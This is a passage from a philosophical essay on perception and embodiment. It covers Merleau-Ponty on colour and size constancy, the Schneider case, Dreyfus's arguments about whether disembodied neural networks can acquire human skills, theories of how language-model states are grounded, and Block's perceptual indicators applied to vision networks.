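Matherne's own proposal uses Merleau-Ponty's notion of style. You can recognise a friend's manner in everything he says and does without being able to give a formula for it. Merleau-Ponty thinks ordinary things also have such a manner. A glass's fragility, stiffness, transparency and ring all express one way of being a glass. Someone who picks up an unfamiliar mug expects a handle on the hidden side, not a spike, though she cannot say exactly what the handle will be like. According to Matherne, the body anticipates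 the mug's other sides by recognising its style, so each view passes into the next without an act of judgement to connect them. Colours also belong to a thing's style. Merleau-Ponty says the blue of a carpet would be a different blue if it were not "a woolly blue".

Matherne makes a good case that Merleau-Ponty held this view, but the view doesn't fully explain constancy. If style is whatever unites a thing's appearances, and the perceiver unites them by recognising that style, we still need to know how she recognises it from the few appearances she has encountered. The view also has trouble explaining how she tells apart two sheets from the same packet. Their styles are nearly identical, yet she keeps track of each one, presumably by where it lies and how it moves.

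### Motor intentionality, the intentional arc and maximal grip

Kelly, Noë and Matherne all give the body a kind of understanding of its own, which Merleau-Ponty calls motor intentionality. In philosophy, intentionality means being directed at something, as a thought about a cup is directed at the cup. Merleau-Ponty holds that a hand reaching for the cup is also directed at it, and that the person needs no thought or inner picture of the cup to guide the hand. His best example is a good typist, who may be unable to say where the letters are on the keyboard even though her fingers find them. He calls this "knowledge in the hands". In the same way, he holds that the unseen back of the lamp is present to someone who sees the front because she could reach round and touch it.

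Merleau-Ponty used the term "intentional arc" for what ties a person's perception and movement to her past, her plans and her social situation, so that the things she perceives already matter to her. Hubert Dreyfus later used the term for a loop between skill and perception. A practised climber sees holds in a rock face that a beginner misses, and by using them she learns to see more. Maximal grip is the tendency to move to the position from which one can best see or handle a thing. For sight, this means balancing richness and clarity, as when a viewer stands close enough to a painting to see the brushwork but far enough away to take in the composition.

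### The Schneider case

Merleau-Ponty's best-known evidence for these ideas is the case of Schneider, a patient of Gelb and Goldstein who was injured in the First World War at 24. During a long rehabilitation in Frankfurt, he learned to make wallets and worked slowly but very precisely.

Schneider could reach quickly for a mosquito bite and wipe his nose, but he could not point to his nose when asked. He could sew leather but not draw a circle in the air. To give a military salute, he had to imagine himself on parade. He found his way home, yet he walked past Goldstein's house without recognising it unless he had set out to go there.

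He also could not recognise objects just by looking at them. When an examiner showed him a fountain pen with its clip hidden, he said it was black, blue and shiny, long like a stick, and might be some sort of instrument. After the examiner turned the clip towards him, he decided it must be a pencil or a fountain pen, touched his breast pocket and said it went there, for making notes. He had similar trouble with simple analogies, such as "fur is to cat as plumage is to bird", which he understood only after working through them step by step.

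Merleau-Ponty argued that if Schneider had to represent the position of his nose to wipe it, he should have been able to use the same representation to point to it. Since he could not, Merleau-Ponty concluded that practical movement doesn't rely on representing positions in that way. He also concluded that Schneider had lost neither his senses nor his intellect. Schneider understood the instructions and reasoned soundly about the pen, but he had to reason where other people simply see. Merleau-Ponty attributed this to a weakening of the intentional arc, which left Schneider bound to actual situations and unable to place himself in merely possible ones.

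There are serious doubts about the case. Çavuş and Yoshimi report that two later examiners, Bay and Jung, noticed Schneider producing visual symptoms when he suspected critical examiners were watching him, but not when he thought no one was. Some critics think he had learned to do what Gelb and Goldstein wanted. He later ran a grocery shop and became mayor of his small town, though he may have recovered by then. Those who accept the symptoms disagree about the diagnosis. Çavuş and Yoshimi favour visual form agnosia, in which a person sees colours and textures but cannot make out shapes. Doctors have documented only a handful of such patients, who differ greatly from one another.

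Çavuş and Yoshimi also question whether the case counts against representations. They distinguish two kinds:

- *Orienting and binding representations* are brain states that combine information from several senses and guide movement. Similar stimuli reactivate them, and a person may have them without attention.
- *Explicit representations* have the structure of a statement, such as "there is a fly on my arm", and go with focused attention.

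Even a simple machine can have representations of the first kind. A Braitenberg vehicle is an imaginary robot with a few sensors wired straight to a motor. Two of them can circle each other indefinitely, because each one's sensor activity varies with the other's position and steers its motor. On this account, Schneider kept the representations that guide reaching and sewing but lost some of the explicit ones, especially those people use to act on a request or to pretend. This fits the anatomy as Çavuş and Yoshimi describe it, in which one visual pathway guides reaching and grasping and another supports recognizing objects. Schneider's injury would have damaged the second pathway.

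Recent work on "representational drift" has found that, in several species, the patterns of brain activity that accompany a stable skill change substantially over days and weeks. There may therefore be no lasting brain state that represents, for example, the position of a cup. Çavuş and Yoshimi reply that many brain circuits are stable for years, and that a pattern that lasts only as long as a reach for the cup can still guide the reach.

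Çavuş and Yoshimi's account explains the mosquito bite better than Merleau-Ponty's does. Something in Schneider must have registered where the bite was, or his hand would have gone elsewhere. A state that guides the hand because it carries that information is a representation in the sense defined earlier. Dreyfus could accept that such states exist and refuse to call them representations, but then the disagreement would be mostly about a word. The account is debatable as a reading of Merleau-Ponty, though, because Çavuş and Yoshimi say that Schneider's motor intentionality was intact, whereas Merleau-Ponty introduces the term while describing what Schneider lacks.

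Schneider could thread a needle but could not recognise a pen by looking at it. If his motor skill was intact, then being able to act skilfully is not enough for ordinary seeing. His case cannot establish whether it is necessary, because he had a working body throughout.

### From constancy to a body

Allen, in *Merleau Ponty and Naive Realism*, quotes Merleau-Ponty's claim that "the theory of the body is already a theory of perception". Kelly's account of constancy suggests an argument for it:

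1. People see things as keeping their colour and size while the light and the distance change.
2. To do this they must take the light and the distance into account, and they do so by sensing how their present view falls short of the best one.
3. They feel this shortfall as a tension, which draws them to move their eyes, their body or the thing itself.
4. Only a creature with a body that can act can feel such a tension.
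5. So the content of human perception depends on having a body.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Nearly everyone accepts the first, the third is plausible as a description of careful looking, and the fourth follows from what Kelly means by a tension. But an opponent can reject the second by agreeing that people take the light into account while denying that they do so by sensing a norm.

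Cohen, in *Computation and the Ambiguity of Perception*, gives the opponent an alternative. On his view, the state of the visual system depends on both the object and the conditions in which a person sees it. From that state and some information about the conditions, the system computes the object's colour or size. The person need not be aware of the computation or feel any pull. Cohen supports this with colour-matching experiments in which people can treat a lit and a shaded patch of the same wall as alike or different, depending on the instructions. They can also match the illumination itself. Similarly, Norman notes that people reading a book in uneven light can report either the colour of the page or the colour of the light it reflects. Both facts make sense if, as *Colour Constancy Illumination and Matching* proposes, appearances have two parts, with one hue, saturation and lightness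 for the material and another for the lighting. The half-shaded sheet would then look constant in its material colour and varied in its lighting colour, and no norm would be involved.

Kelly could object that these tasks make people attend to the light, and that this changes how they see. That objection is harder to make against Cohen's other evidence, an effect that occurs without anyone having to think about the lighting. If you put a small piece of grey paper on a large coloured sheet and cover both with tissue paper, the grey takes on an often vivid tinge of the complementary colour. Without the tissue, the tinge is much weaker or absent. Cohen follows researchers who think that the visual system interprets the colour of the surround as coloured light and corrects the grey for it.

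The opponent can also question whether the pull towards a better view explains how the woman at the desk separates the light from the surface. To feel that tilting the sheet towards the lamp would improve her view, she must already be sensitive to the difference between dim light and dark paper, since tilting grey paper would not make it white. So the pull may depend on her having already separated the two, in which case it cannot explain how she does it. Kelly's best reply is that the pull and the separation happen together and neither comes first. That may be true, but it needs evidence beyond the fact that people feel the pull.

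Cohen also cites colour constancy in goldfish and honeybees, and size constancy in newborn babies, to argue that constancy does not depend on general powers of reasoning. Kelly can agree, since he thinks that animals respond to the same norms, and all of these creatures have bodies. The babies are a greater problem for Noë, because they have had almost no time to learn how an object's appearance changes as they move. At least some of the knowledge he describes would therefore have to be inborn.

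Feeling a pull to move is also different from being able to move. A person who becomes completely paralysed does not stop seeing paper as white. A defender of the argument can reply that the readiness to move survives the paralysis, or that a body is needed only while someone is learning to see. Experiments on animals that differ in how much they move themselves can test the second reply. But that reply gives up Merleau-Ponty's view that the body plays a part in every act of seeing, and is closer to Searle's view that a brain with the right history could see without a body. Networks trained for colour constancy can test whether constancy as such requires a felt norm, though their success would not prove that people do without one.

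## Arguments about whether networks can perceive without a body

In papers published in 1996 and 2002, Hubert Dreyfus argued that neural networks supported Merleau-Ponty's account of skill, and that without bodies they would never sort the things around them as people do. The conversational language models built since then have made the second claim harder to defend.

### Skill without stored propositions

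Dreyfus argues in *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment* (1996) that people stop relying on rules as they become experts. A learner driver follows rules about things that anyone can recognise, such as changing to second gear when the speedometer reads ten miles an hour. Later she goes by the sound of the engine, which nobody can describe well enough to put in a rule, and eventually she slows down for a bend without working anything out. Dreyfus supports this view with an experiment that he and his brother carried out on Julio Kaplan, a former international junior chess champion. Kaplan had to add up numbers at about one a second while playing chess at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. He more than held his own over a series of games, although he had almost no attention left for analysis.

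Dreyfus objects to the idea that an expert who is not applying rules is instead reminded of similar situations. He argues that any two situations are similar in many respects, so she would have to grasp what matters about the present one before the right memory could come to mind. A neural network avoids this problem. If a network is trained to produce moves from chess positions, each example shifts its weights a little, and afterwards it responds to new positions without looking up old ones. When it responds to a new position as it did to an old one, it treats the two as similar without needing a prior measure of similarity. Dreyfus thought that a large enough network could tell apart the roughly 50,000 types of position that a chess master distinguishes. This way of learning fits Merleau-Ponty's intentional arc, in which past experience changes how things look to a person and what the person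 feels drawn to do.

Dreyfus (2002), in *Intelligence without representation*, concludes that skilled action requires no representations, in the mind or in the brain. To explain how a tennis player's arm reaches the right position if nothing in her represents that position, he draws on the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman. On Freeman's theory, learning shapes the connections in an animal's brain so that its activity tends to settle into stable patterns, called attractors, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley. The slope at each point determines where the ball goes next, so nothing has to represent the bottom for the ball to get there, and brain activity can reach an attractor in the same way. Dreyfus admits that an attractor is a representation in a "very weak sense", since it incorporates past experience and leads to action.

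He is right that nobody writes propositions into a network's weights. But this concerns only how a network stores what it has learned. Even if its weights hold nothing but dispositions, a network could still respond to an input by computing activations that work as premises. Beliefs may also be dispositions, so storing skill as dispositions does not rule out beliefs.

### The generalisation argument

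Dreyfus's second claim rests on a problem about similarity. Suppose a network trained on photographs of dining chairs to output "seat" is then shown a small table and a tree stump. It gives that label to the table, which also has four wooden legs, but not to the stump. The designer would say the network has failed to generalise, but Dreyfus points out that one could equally say it had been sorting by a different similarity all along, unnoticed. People on a walk group the stump with the chairs because they get tired and their knees bend backwards, whereas a flamingo, he remarks, would not see a chair as something to sit on.

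His argument runs as follows.

1. A network can learn human skills only if it treats as alike the things that people treat as alike.
2. Any two things are alike in countless ways and different in countless others, so the training examples alone do not settle which likeness the network will pick up.
3. People nevertheless generalise in much the same way, so something must narrow the options for them.
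4. Three things do so. The inborn structure of the brain rules out many responses from the start. The body affects what people meet early and often, such as objects within reach. The body also determines what counts as success, which for Merleau-Ponty means a better grip on the situation.
5. A network without a body has no up or down, no front or back, no direction in which it moves more easily, and nothing at stake when it fails.
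6. The odds are therefore overwhelmingly against its generalising as people do.

Dreyfus's 1996 paper concludes that networks will not acquire our skills until someone puts them "into robots with a body structure like ours". But it allows that a disembodied being could master chess on an imagined board if it could somehow perceive or imagine the position and respond in a way that changed it. Dreyfus calls this an attenuated kind of embodiment, and he thinks it was the kind that mattered most to Merleau-Ponty, who has little to say about the body's actual shape. The human shape matters for getting around in a world that people have arranged for themselves.

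Language models have no bodies, yet a chatbot will readily tell a tired hiker to sit on a stump. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) cites an experiment in which language models passed the Turing test, where a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Networks without bodies now sort things much as people do, at least in conversation.

This counts against the conclusion but not against the premise about similarity. Networks trained on text had help in finding the similarities that people see. People write about sitting on stumps because their knees bend, and how often things occur in text depends on what matters to embodied writers. In many models, human ratings also help define success. Two of the three constraints can therefore reach a network through people's writing and ratings. Dreyfus notes that a trainer may choose the order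 of the examples and that a researcher may define success, but he did not foresee training material written by millions of people. The weak step is from the fourth premise to the conclusion. Even if having bodies explains why people generalise alike, it does not follow that every learner needs a body of its own.

A defender of Dreyfus can reply that agreement in ordinary conversation may hide differences in what networks and people treat as similar, and that these differences would show up in unusual cases. She can also reply that calling a stump a seat is not the same as seeing it as one. The second reply matters more here, because a network that perceives as people do would have to group things by how they look in the same way people do. For example, it would have to group the shaded half of a white sheet with the lit half rather than with a grey card. Fluent talk about paper is poor evidence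 that a network does this. So the success of language models weakens the argument about skill in general much more than it weakens the argument about perception.

### Models of grasping and seeing

Kelly, who explains constancy by a felt pull towards a better view, had earlier helped model Merleau-Ponty's ideas with networks. Borrett, Kelly and Kwan (2000), in *Phenomenology, dynamical neural networks and brain function*, begin with Schneider, the patient who could grasp his nose but not point to it. They infer that grasping and pointing involve different ways of understanding where something is. Someone who points compares the position of her hand with that of the target, whereas someone who grabs a coffee mug makes one smooth movement, which Merleau-Ponty describes as "magically at its completion" from the outset.

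Their model of grasping is a recurrent network that controls movement about a single joint. The network's output feeds back into it as input. Three numbers describe the limb at each moment: the activity of the muscle driving the movement, that of the opposing muscle, and the angle of the joint. In a normal movement, the driving muscle fires, then the opposing one, and then the driving muscle again, weakly. The researchers trained the network to reproduce this sequence as a path through the space of these three numbers, with the end of the movement as an attractor. Given a starting state, the network runs to the end without comparing the limb's actual position with an intended one. A farther object takes more steps to reach, so the number of steps can measure distance in a system that has no coordinates for objects.

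A second network, which dealt with vision, was trained on sequences of nine images. Each sequence showed one of two simple objects turning and moving until it reached a standard view, with four sequences per object. After training, the network could start from one view of an object and run through the following images to the standard view, even from some views not in its training. Borrett and colleagues compare this with Merleau-Ponty's idea that a perceiver who sees one view of a thing anticipates further views, and so needs no stored three-dimensional model of it.

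Neither network has a body, and the paper quotes Dreyfus's passage about robots as an objection. It replies that scientists know enough about the nervous system to model a controller that acts and perceives *as if* it had a human body, and that only a full reproduction of human experience would require a real body.

The answer is partly right, because the structure of a limb does enter the grasping network through the muscle pattern it learned. But people who already knew about the body chose that pattern and decided which view of each object was the standard one, so they supplied what Dreyfus says the body supplies. On Kelly's account of constancy, the best view of a thing draws the perceiver to move. In the network, the best view is the last image of a training sequence, and the network reaches it by producing more images, whereas a person would turn the object round. The models are good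 evidence that a system can reach a target without explicitly comparing positions, but not that it feels any tension on the way.

The grasping network has representations in the sense used since the first section, although Borrett and colleagues also claim to have avoided them. The network's states carry information about the angle of the limb, and they produce the right next state because they carry that information.

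### Deep learning without representations

Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023), in *Rejecting Cognitivism*, extend Dreyfus's first claim to deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. In their method, which they call computational phenomenology, a researcher picks out a single process in lived experience and compares it with how a trained network solves a similar task. They deliberately leave out the brain and any question about the external world that might cause the experience.

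Beckmann and colleagues argue against the view that a network's activations are symbols, each of which stands for something in the world. Whoever sets up a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, decides what its symbols mean, but nobody assigns meanings to a network's hidden layers. They think researchers who read symbols into these layers do so out of philosophical habit, not because they have discovered symbols there. An engineer can extract a layer's activations and reuse them for another task, but this makes them representations for the engineer, not for the network.

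The proposal describes networks in Merleau-Ponty's vocabulary rather than in terms of symbols. It treats training as a search for an optimal grip on the data, and past examples as sediment that settles into the weights and collectively affects the response to every new input.

- The psychologist Max Wertheimer had a subject look at a room through a mirror that tilted it by 45 degrees. After a few minutes the room suddenly looked upright. Merleau-Ponty thought that the objects in the room, and faces above all, acted as anchor points for the shift. RotNet is a network that learned to tell whether someone has turned a photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and maps of its activations suggest that it also relies on objects and faces.
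- Jean-Paul Sartre observed that someone who pictures the Pantheon may be unable to count its columns, which would be strange if she were consulting a stored copy. A technique called DeepDream alters random noise until an image network responds strongly to a chosen label. The resulting pictures are indeterminate in a similar way, and they mix several viewpoints.

These similarities are interesting but don't prove much. Faces in photographs are usually upright, so any system that can detect faces has a reason to use them as a clue, whether or not it resembles a person in other ways. The proposal also gives the body an odd role. Beckmann and colleagues treat a network as a model of what the *lived* body does, meaning the body as its owner experiences it. A network can model this without having a body, just as a model of digestion can work without a stomach. But a model of digestion doesn't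 digest anything, and likewise the network's success as a model cannot show that a bodiless system perceives.

The proposal creates a problem for anyone who wants to understand a particular network. Beckmann and colleagues think that a network's processing does not break down into operations on meaningful parts. They do not regard this as a weakness, because people's own habits are opaque to them too. But this is no reason to expect habits to be opaque to an investigator. If a driving system mistakes a shadow for a kerb, an engineer will want to find the state that carried the wrong information and correct it. She can't look for that state if no part of the process is about anything.

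Accepting the argument may not require giving up representations, because it is directed at symbols, and a representation need not be a symbol that stands one-to-one for a thing. One could accept everything Beckmann and colleagues say about training as sedimentation and still look for looser kinds of representation. They allow that an engineer might use their framework for some processes and a representational one for others.

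### Inherited background

Dreyfus is best known for an earlier argument, against programs that follow explicit rules. *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)* (Martin and Williams, 2025) reconstructs it from his writings on chess. He never said that computers could not in principle play the game well, although a popular story claims he did. In a 1965 report he called it uncomputable in practice, and Martin and Williams find that he based this on the problems with three possible methods. A program could trace every possible continuation, but Claude Shannon had put the number of possible games at 10¹²⁰ or more. It could use a formula that makes searching unnecessary, as in the matchstick game nim, but no such formula is known for chess. Or it could use rules of thumb to discard pointless moves. Dreyfus thought this would fail too, because experts cannot put all their know-how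 into rules, and part of that know-how is knowing when to break them.

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It searched huge numbers of continuations, but it also stored 700,000 games by grandmasters. When the position on the board had occurred in one of them, the program checked which move had followed, how often players had chosen it, how strong they were and how the game had ended. It gave a bonus to moves with a good record, and sometimes it followed a proven line without calculating. The program could therefore use what grandmasters knew without their having to explain it. Martin and Williams call the stored games a "material sedimentation of human intelligence" and argue that Dreyfus had overlooked this way for a machine to use human know-how.

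They think that ChatGPT works in a similar way, and half-seriously call Deep Blue's collection of games an early large language model. The comparison is loose, because Deep Blue looked up individual games by explicit rules, whereas training a language model changes its weights, much as in Dreyfus's account of networks. But both systems draw on what skilled people did, without depending on the rules those people could state.

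Martin and Williams write about know-how and do not discuss Searle's Background, but their point extends to it. The Background consists of capacities that people rarely spell out. Hardly anyone has written that you should not cut a cake with a mower. But people's understanding of this affects which words they write together, so "lawn" appears with "mower" and "cake" with "knife". A network that learns to predict those words has to treat "cut the cake" differently from "cut the grass", although no sentence in its training text gives the reason. Training also avoids the regress that Searle saw in spelling out instructions, because it changes the network's dispositions directly.

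Chess is an unusually favourable case for passing on background through text, because the record of a game contains the whole position and the move itself is the skilled act. When someone cuts a cake, the skilled act is a bodily movement, which a written account doesn't contain. A network might therefore learn from text to talk sensibly about cakes without learning to cut one.

Text leaves out even more of what goes into seeing. Someone who looks at a half-shaded sheet will normally write "a white sheet". She seldom mentions the background that made it look white to her, such as the light in the room. Novelists do describe shadows, and painting manuals explain how to mix their colours, but the network mostly receives only the judgement that perception produces. A text-trained network could therefore learn much of the background to human conversation but rather little of the background to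 human sight.

### Theories of what a state is about

A critic can go further and deny that a text-trained network represents anything except words. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made this objection in 2020 with a story, which Williams retells in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025). Two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other telegraph messages. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers. It may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never encountered a coconut, and Bender and Koller conclude that it doesn't know what the message means.

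Whether a network can perceive without a body depends on grounding, which is whatever connects an internal state to the thing it is about. Philosophers have three main kinds of theory about this connection, which we can compare using one example. A language model that has processed only text answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland. The question is whether any state inside the model represents the country or the city, or only the two words.

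On a causal theory, a state represents whatever reliably causes or accompanies it. A state of the visual system that occurs exactly when a coconut is in view would represent coconuts. The word "Poland" in the question causes the model's state. The country is much farther back in the causal chain, since it affected the people who wrote about it. Such an indirect link may be enough, but Williams sees a serious obstacle, because people constantly write about things that are absent, past, merely possible or fictional, so a word's occurrence is weak evidence that the thing is present. A simple causal theory therefore favours the view that the state is about the word. To show that it is about Poland, a causal theorist would need to explain why the state represents the country and not a nearer link in the chain.

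Functional theories appeal to what a state or behaviour is for, which they usually determine from its history. For example, frogs snap at small dark flying things. The habit survived because those things were mostly flies, so a frog that catches something inedible has made a mistake. Williams uses this idea to work out what task a language model performs. Pre-training adjusts the model's weights to make the word that came next in the text more likely, whether or not the text was true. Many models then undergo reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, another network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further training. If the raters prefer correct answers, then correctness has helped shape the model.

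If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it for a while, a model that had only been pre-trained would still succeed by answering "Warsaw", because that would still be the most likely next word. A model further trained to prefer true answers would get the question wrong if it gave the same answer. On a functional theory, the second model therefore has the better claim to represent Poland's capital. However, raters reward what they *believe* to be correct, and raters who had missed the news would keep rewarding "Warsaw". The second stage of training may therefore teach a model to match human opinion rather than the facts.

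Structural theories, Williams's main subject, explain representation as a pattern of relations among internal states that mirrors a pattern of relations among things. Rats have brain cells that become active when the animal is in particular places, and the cells for neighbouring places strongly excite one another. In several models of how mammals plan routes, the animal uses these connections as a map to find the shortest way to a goal.

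Mirroring alone is not enough, because it can occur by chance. For example, distances among the states of a frog's brain might match distances among asteroids in another galaxy. Williams therefore adds two conditions. Later processing has to be sensitive to the relation between the states, and the system has to succeed at its task *because* the states match the things in question.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) ran an experiment that is relevant to the first condition. They gave language models the question about France with its answer, Paris, followed by the question about Poland. In certain layers the models added a particular vector, a list of numbers, to the current activation, which changed the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The researchers then added the same vector while a model was processing other countries, and got Beijing for China and Mogadishu for Somalia. Often the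 addition only moved the right capital up the model's ranking of possible next words, and in 37 per cent of cases it had no effect. Williams speculates that the model computes the step from France to Paris and then takes the same step from Poland. If so, the model is sensitive to a relation between its states. The result also counts against the idea that a network's processing has no meaningful parts, since the researchers isolated one step and could mostly predict its effect.

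The second condition is harder to test, because the pattern of real capitals and the pattern of words in text are very similar. The model might rely entirely on the way "Poland" and "Warsaw" occur together. Williams proposes altering the activations to match either the real capitals or the word pattern more closely, and seeing which change helps the model more. The two patterns probably differ for a country like Australia, whose name is likely to occur more often with Sydney than with Canberra.

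Nobody in Williams's survey had run this comparison. Chen and colleagues (2023) came closest. They found directions in two models' activations that corresponded to latitude and longitude. Pushing the activations away from a city's true coordinates made the models much worse at naming its country, and pushing them towards the true coordinates made the models slightly better. But they did not try the rival word pattern. They also judged the answers by whether they were factually correct, although the models had only learned to predict words. The evidence so far makes a structural link to real places plausible but does not establish it.

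Even firm evidence that a network represents colours would not settle whether it perceives them. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that in three text-trained models, similarities among the activations for colour words modestly matched similarities among the colours themselves. If the models use this match, they may have an iconic representation of how colours are related. Like a colour chart, it would represent these relations without detecting light or having a point of view. A theory of grounding can explain what a state is about, but not whether the state is a perception, because a judgement can be about the same colour.

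### Borrowed grounding and digital agents

Williams looks for grounding inside the network. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, find it in the people who write the training text and read the answers. They compare two routes from a person's question to a claim about the world. She can consult reliable texts and interpret them, or she can prompt a model and interpret its output. Let *h* be her situation, including what she knows and what she wants to find out. *P*_human(*h*) is the set of propositions that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable texts in that situation, and *P*_AI(*h*) is the set that she would read off the model's output. The model is sound in *h* if

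*P*_AI(*h*) ⊆ *P*_human(*h*)

that is, if everything in the first set also belongs to the second. It hallucinates if its output includes a proposition that the texts do not support. If the texts have not caught up with the move to Kraków, "Warsaw" is false but is not a hallucination.

Unlike language models, people also have direct access to the world through experience. Floridi and colleagues conclude that language models do not solve the problem of grounding but get around it by "exploiting pre-grounded human content". This explains well how a model's answers can be useful even if the model understands nothing. But the framework deliberately leaves out the inner workings of networks and assigns the interpretation of the output to the user, so it cannot by itself settle whether the vector that leads from Poland to Warsaw has content of its own.

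People also commonly borrow grounding from others. Someone who learns from an atlas that Warsaw is the capital of Poland can think about Warsaw, even though her grounding comes from the people who made the atlas. Floridi and colleagues could answer that she has seen other cities. Their case is stronger for perception, because nobody can acquire a perception by reading about it.

Ma and Narayanan accept that intelligence requires grounding but deny that it requires embodiment, by which they mean spatial presence in the physical world. They define intelligence by four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They argue that prediction does not need grounding, since language models predict text well from its statistics. The other three properties do, because an agent has to rank some states of its surroundings as better than others,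 act, and observe what follows. But it can do all of this in a digital environment with consistent rules.

They illustrate the claim with an imaginary language model that works on the internet, where it can write its own tools and use files as memory. A cooperative human gives it the goal of earning a certain amount of money in a fixed time. The agent sells code fixes and small programs, compares what each brings in, and does more of whatever pays best. The human passes the checks that websites use to keep out bots, but contributes no ideas.

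The conclusion depends heavily on the four-part definition, and Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that other definitions could lead to a different one. Their position is also closer to Dreyfus's than their title suggests. Their agent acts, and its actions change what it encounters next, as Dreyfus required of his disembodied chess player. Neither side thinks that running on a physical computer counts as having a body in any interesting sense. Ma and Narayanan still disagree with Dreyfus about whether such an agent could pick up on what matters to people, and its constant contact with human text and a human partner makes that easier than Dreyfus supposed.

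Ma and Narayanan respond to the objection that only a body can provide physical intuition. They reply that this may be true, but that intelligence does not need physical intuition. This is a fair answer about intelligence, but it helps little with perception, since an agent could do well online with no sense of how a shadow changes the look of paper. Their argument is also about agents that act, so it does not cover a network that only receives photographs. Such a network has no body to move, but its input comes from a definite viewpoint under particular lighting.

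## Tests taken from the psychology of vision

A network might label photographs without seeing what is in them. Psychologists have a similar problem with animals and babies, who cannot say whether they see a thing or only judge it to be there. They have therefore developed experiments that distinguish seeing from judging without relying on the subject's descriptions. Ned Block bases a theory of perception on such experiments in his 2023 book, and other researchers have tried several of them on networks.

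### Block's theory and two objections

Block holds that perception is by its nature nonpropositional, nonconceptual and iconic. A thought may have some of these properties, but it doesn't need them to be a thought. The theory is about creatures that actually exist, and Block is less sure what follows for robots.

The main argument that perception is "nonpropositional" is that people don't see anything corresponding to "not" or "or". Block argues that perception is also "nonconceptual" because babies sort colours into categories before they can use colour concepts. If they do, something other than concepts must do the sorting. Critics doubt both that the babies' categories belong to perception and that the babies lack the concepts.

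Block's account of "iconic" is more exact than the usual comparison with pictures. It has three conditions:

1. The representation changes when the thing it represents changes, and by an amount that depends on how much the thing has changed.
2. A change in the representation alters what it represents, again by degrees.
3. Relations among the representations mirror relations among the properties represented.

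A thermometer meets all three. The representation does not need parts that stand for parts of the thing it represents. For example, if a nerve cell's firing rate stood for a length of time, 50 spikes a second could represent a longer time than 17, even though the higher rate does not contain the lower one as a part.

Block's appeal to degrees is hard to apply to some categories. Block counts seeing a face as perception, but Gross points out in *Iconicity, 2nd-Order Isomorphism, and Perceptual Categorization* that nothing seems to be more of a face than something else. Similarly, a listener either hears a "t" or does not. Gross considers the possible replies in this commentary, which Block answered in the same 2025 symposium. Block could drop the degrees and keep the mirroring. Speech sounds would then have positions in a space of sounds, just as towns can be nearer to or farther from each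 other even though each is simply in one country or another. But some representations have no neighbours. If people see things simply as objects, for example, it is hard to say what family that representation belongs to.

Block could also say that the state that represents a face is iconic because the same state represents the face's curves and shading. Gross compares this with a weather map that is iconic even though the word "HUMID", printed next to Houston, is not.

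Networks raise the same difficulty, because a unit that responds to dogs can be more or less active without representing anything as more or less of a dog. Gross notes that the unit's level of activity might instead indicate how probable the category is.

Beck objects that much of thought is iconic too. Block answers that thought can borrow perceptual materials and put them in a "cognitive envelope". Beck replies that if the envelope is a role, such as being held in working memory, then format no longer separates perception from thought. If it is a propositional structure, like the sentence "My grandmother looks like this" with a picture at the end, then creatures without propositional thought could not have one. Babies younger than about 17 months fail even simple tests of reasoning with "or", yet they evaluate things and make decisions.

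Beck concludes that Block has found the border between propositional thought and everything below it, rather than the border between perception and cognition. Block nearly agrees, saying at one point that "perhaps" the border should be drawn there. He objects to Beck's own criterion, dependence on present stimulation, because a judgement made while looking at something seems to depend on the stimulus too. Beck replies, convincingly, that such a judgement can persist after the person looks away. An iconic state in a network would therefore still need some dependence on its current input to count as perception-like.

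### Four signs, and whether networks show them

Block treats adaptation, rivalry, pop-out and illusory contours as indicators of perception, not as its definition. He admits that the case for each indicator depends on the others, but he considers this circularity harmless because the indicators agree with one another and give the right answer in the clearest cases. In *Seeing fast and thinking slow*, their review of Block's book, Firestone and Phillips ask whether the indicators carry over to artificial systems.

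A convolutional network applies the same small filters to every part of an image. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and updates its representation of each patch using information from the others. A vision-language model combines an image network with a language model so it can answer questions about images.

**Adaptation.** A grey patch looks bluish after a long look at something yellow. Adaptation usually pushes the next perception away from the first one, often only at the same place on the retina. The psychologist Arthur Samuel used it to distinguish what people hear from what they know. He played people words such as "armadillo" with the "d" replaced by noise. They reported hearing the missing sound, and afterwards they were more inclined to hear an ambiguous sound as "b", just as they were after real "d" sounds. Hearing a whole word had no additional effect, since "gift"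 did no more than the meaningless "giss". Block takes this to mean that the listeners perceived the sounds but only recognised the words in thought. Judgements can shift in the opposite direction. When people rated the attractiveness of paintings one after another, each rating moved towards the one before.

An ordinary image network cannot adapt, because its weights are fixed and it computes its activations afresh for every image. In *Incorporating intrinsic suppression in deep neural networks*, Vinken, Boix and Kreiman (2020) gave a convolutional network a simple form of fatigue, in which units responded less if they had recently been active. The network then produced aftereffects consistent with human ones, which is good evidence that fatigue in single units can cause complicated aftereffects. But the researchers built the fatigue in, and a network with fatigue in every unit would adapt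 everywhere, so adaptation could not distinguish its perceptual states from its other states. There seems to be no comparable study of aftereffects in a current vision transformer. When a vision-language model receives several images in one prompt, an earlier image could affect how it processes a later one. A useful test would check whether the resulting shift is in the direction away from the earlier image and confined to one location.

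In **binocular rivalry**, one eye receives a face and the other a house, and the person sees the two images alternately. Mixtures are brief, the images always switch, and how long one lasts does not predict how long the next will. Thinking is different, since a person can be half persuaded by two theories for years. Rivalry occurs even in fruit flies, which Block notes are not known for cognition. The usual explanation is that two groups of nerve cells inhibit each other until the dominant group's response weakens and random noise helps the other take over.

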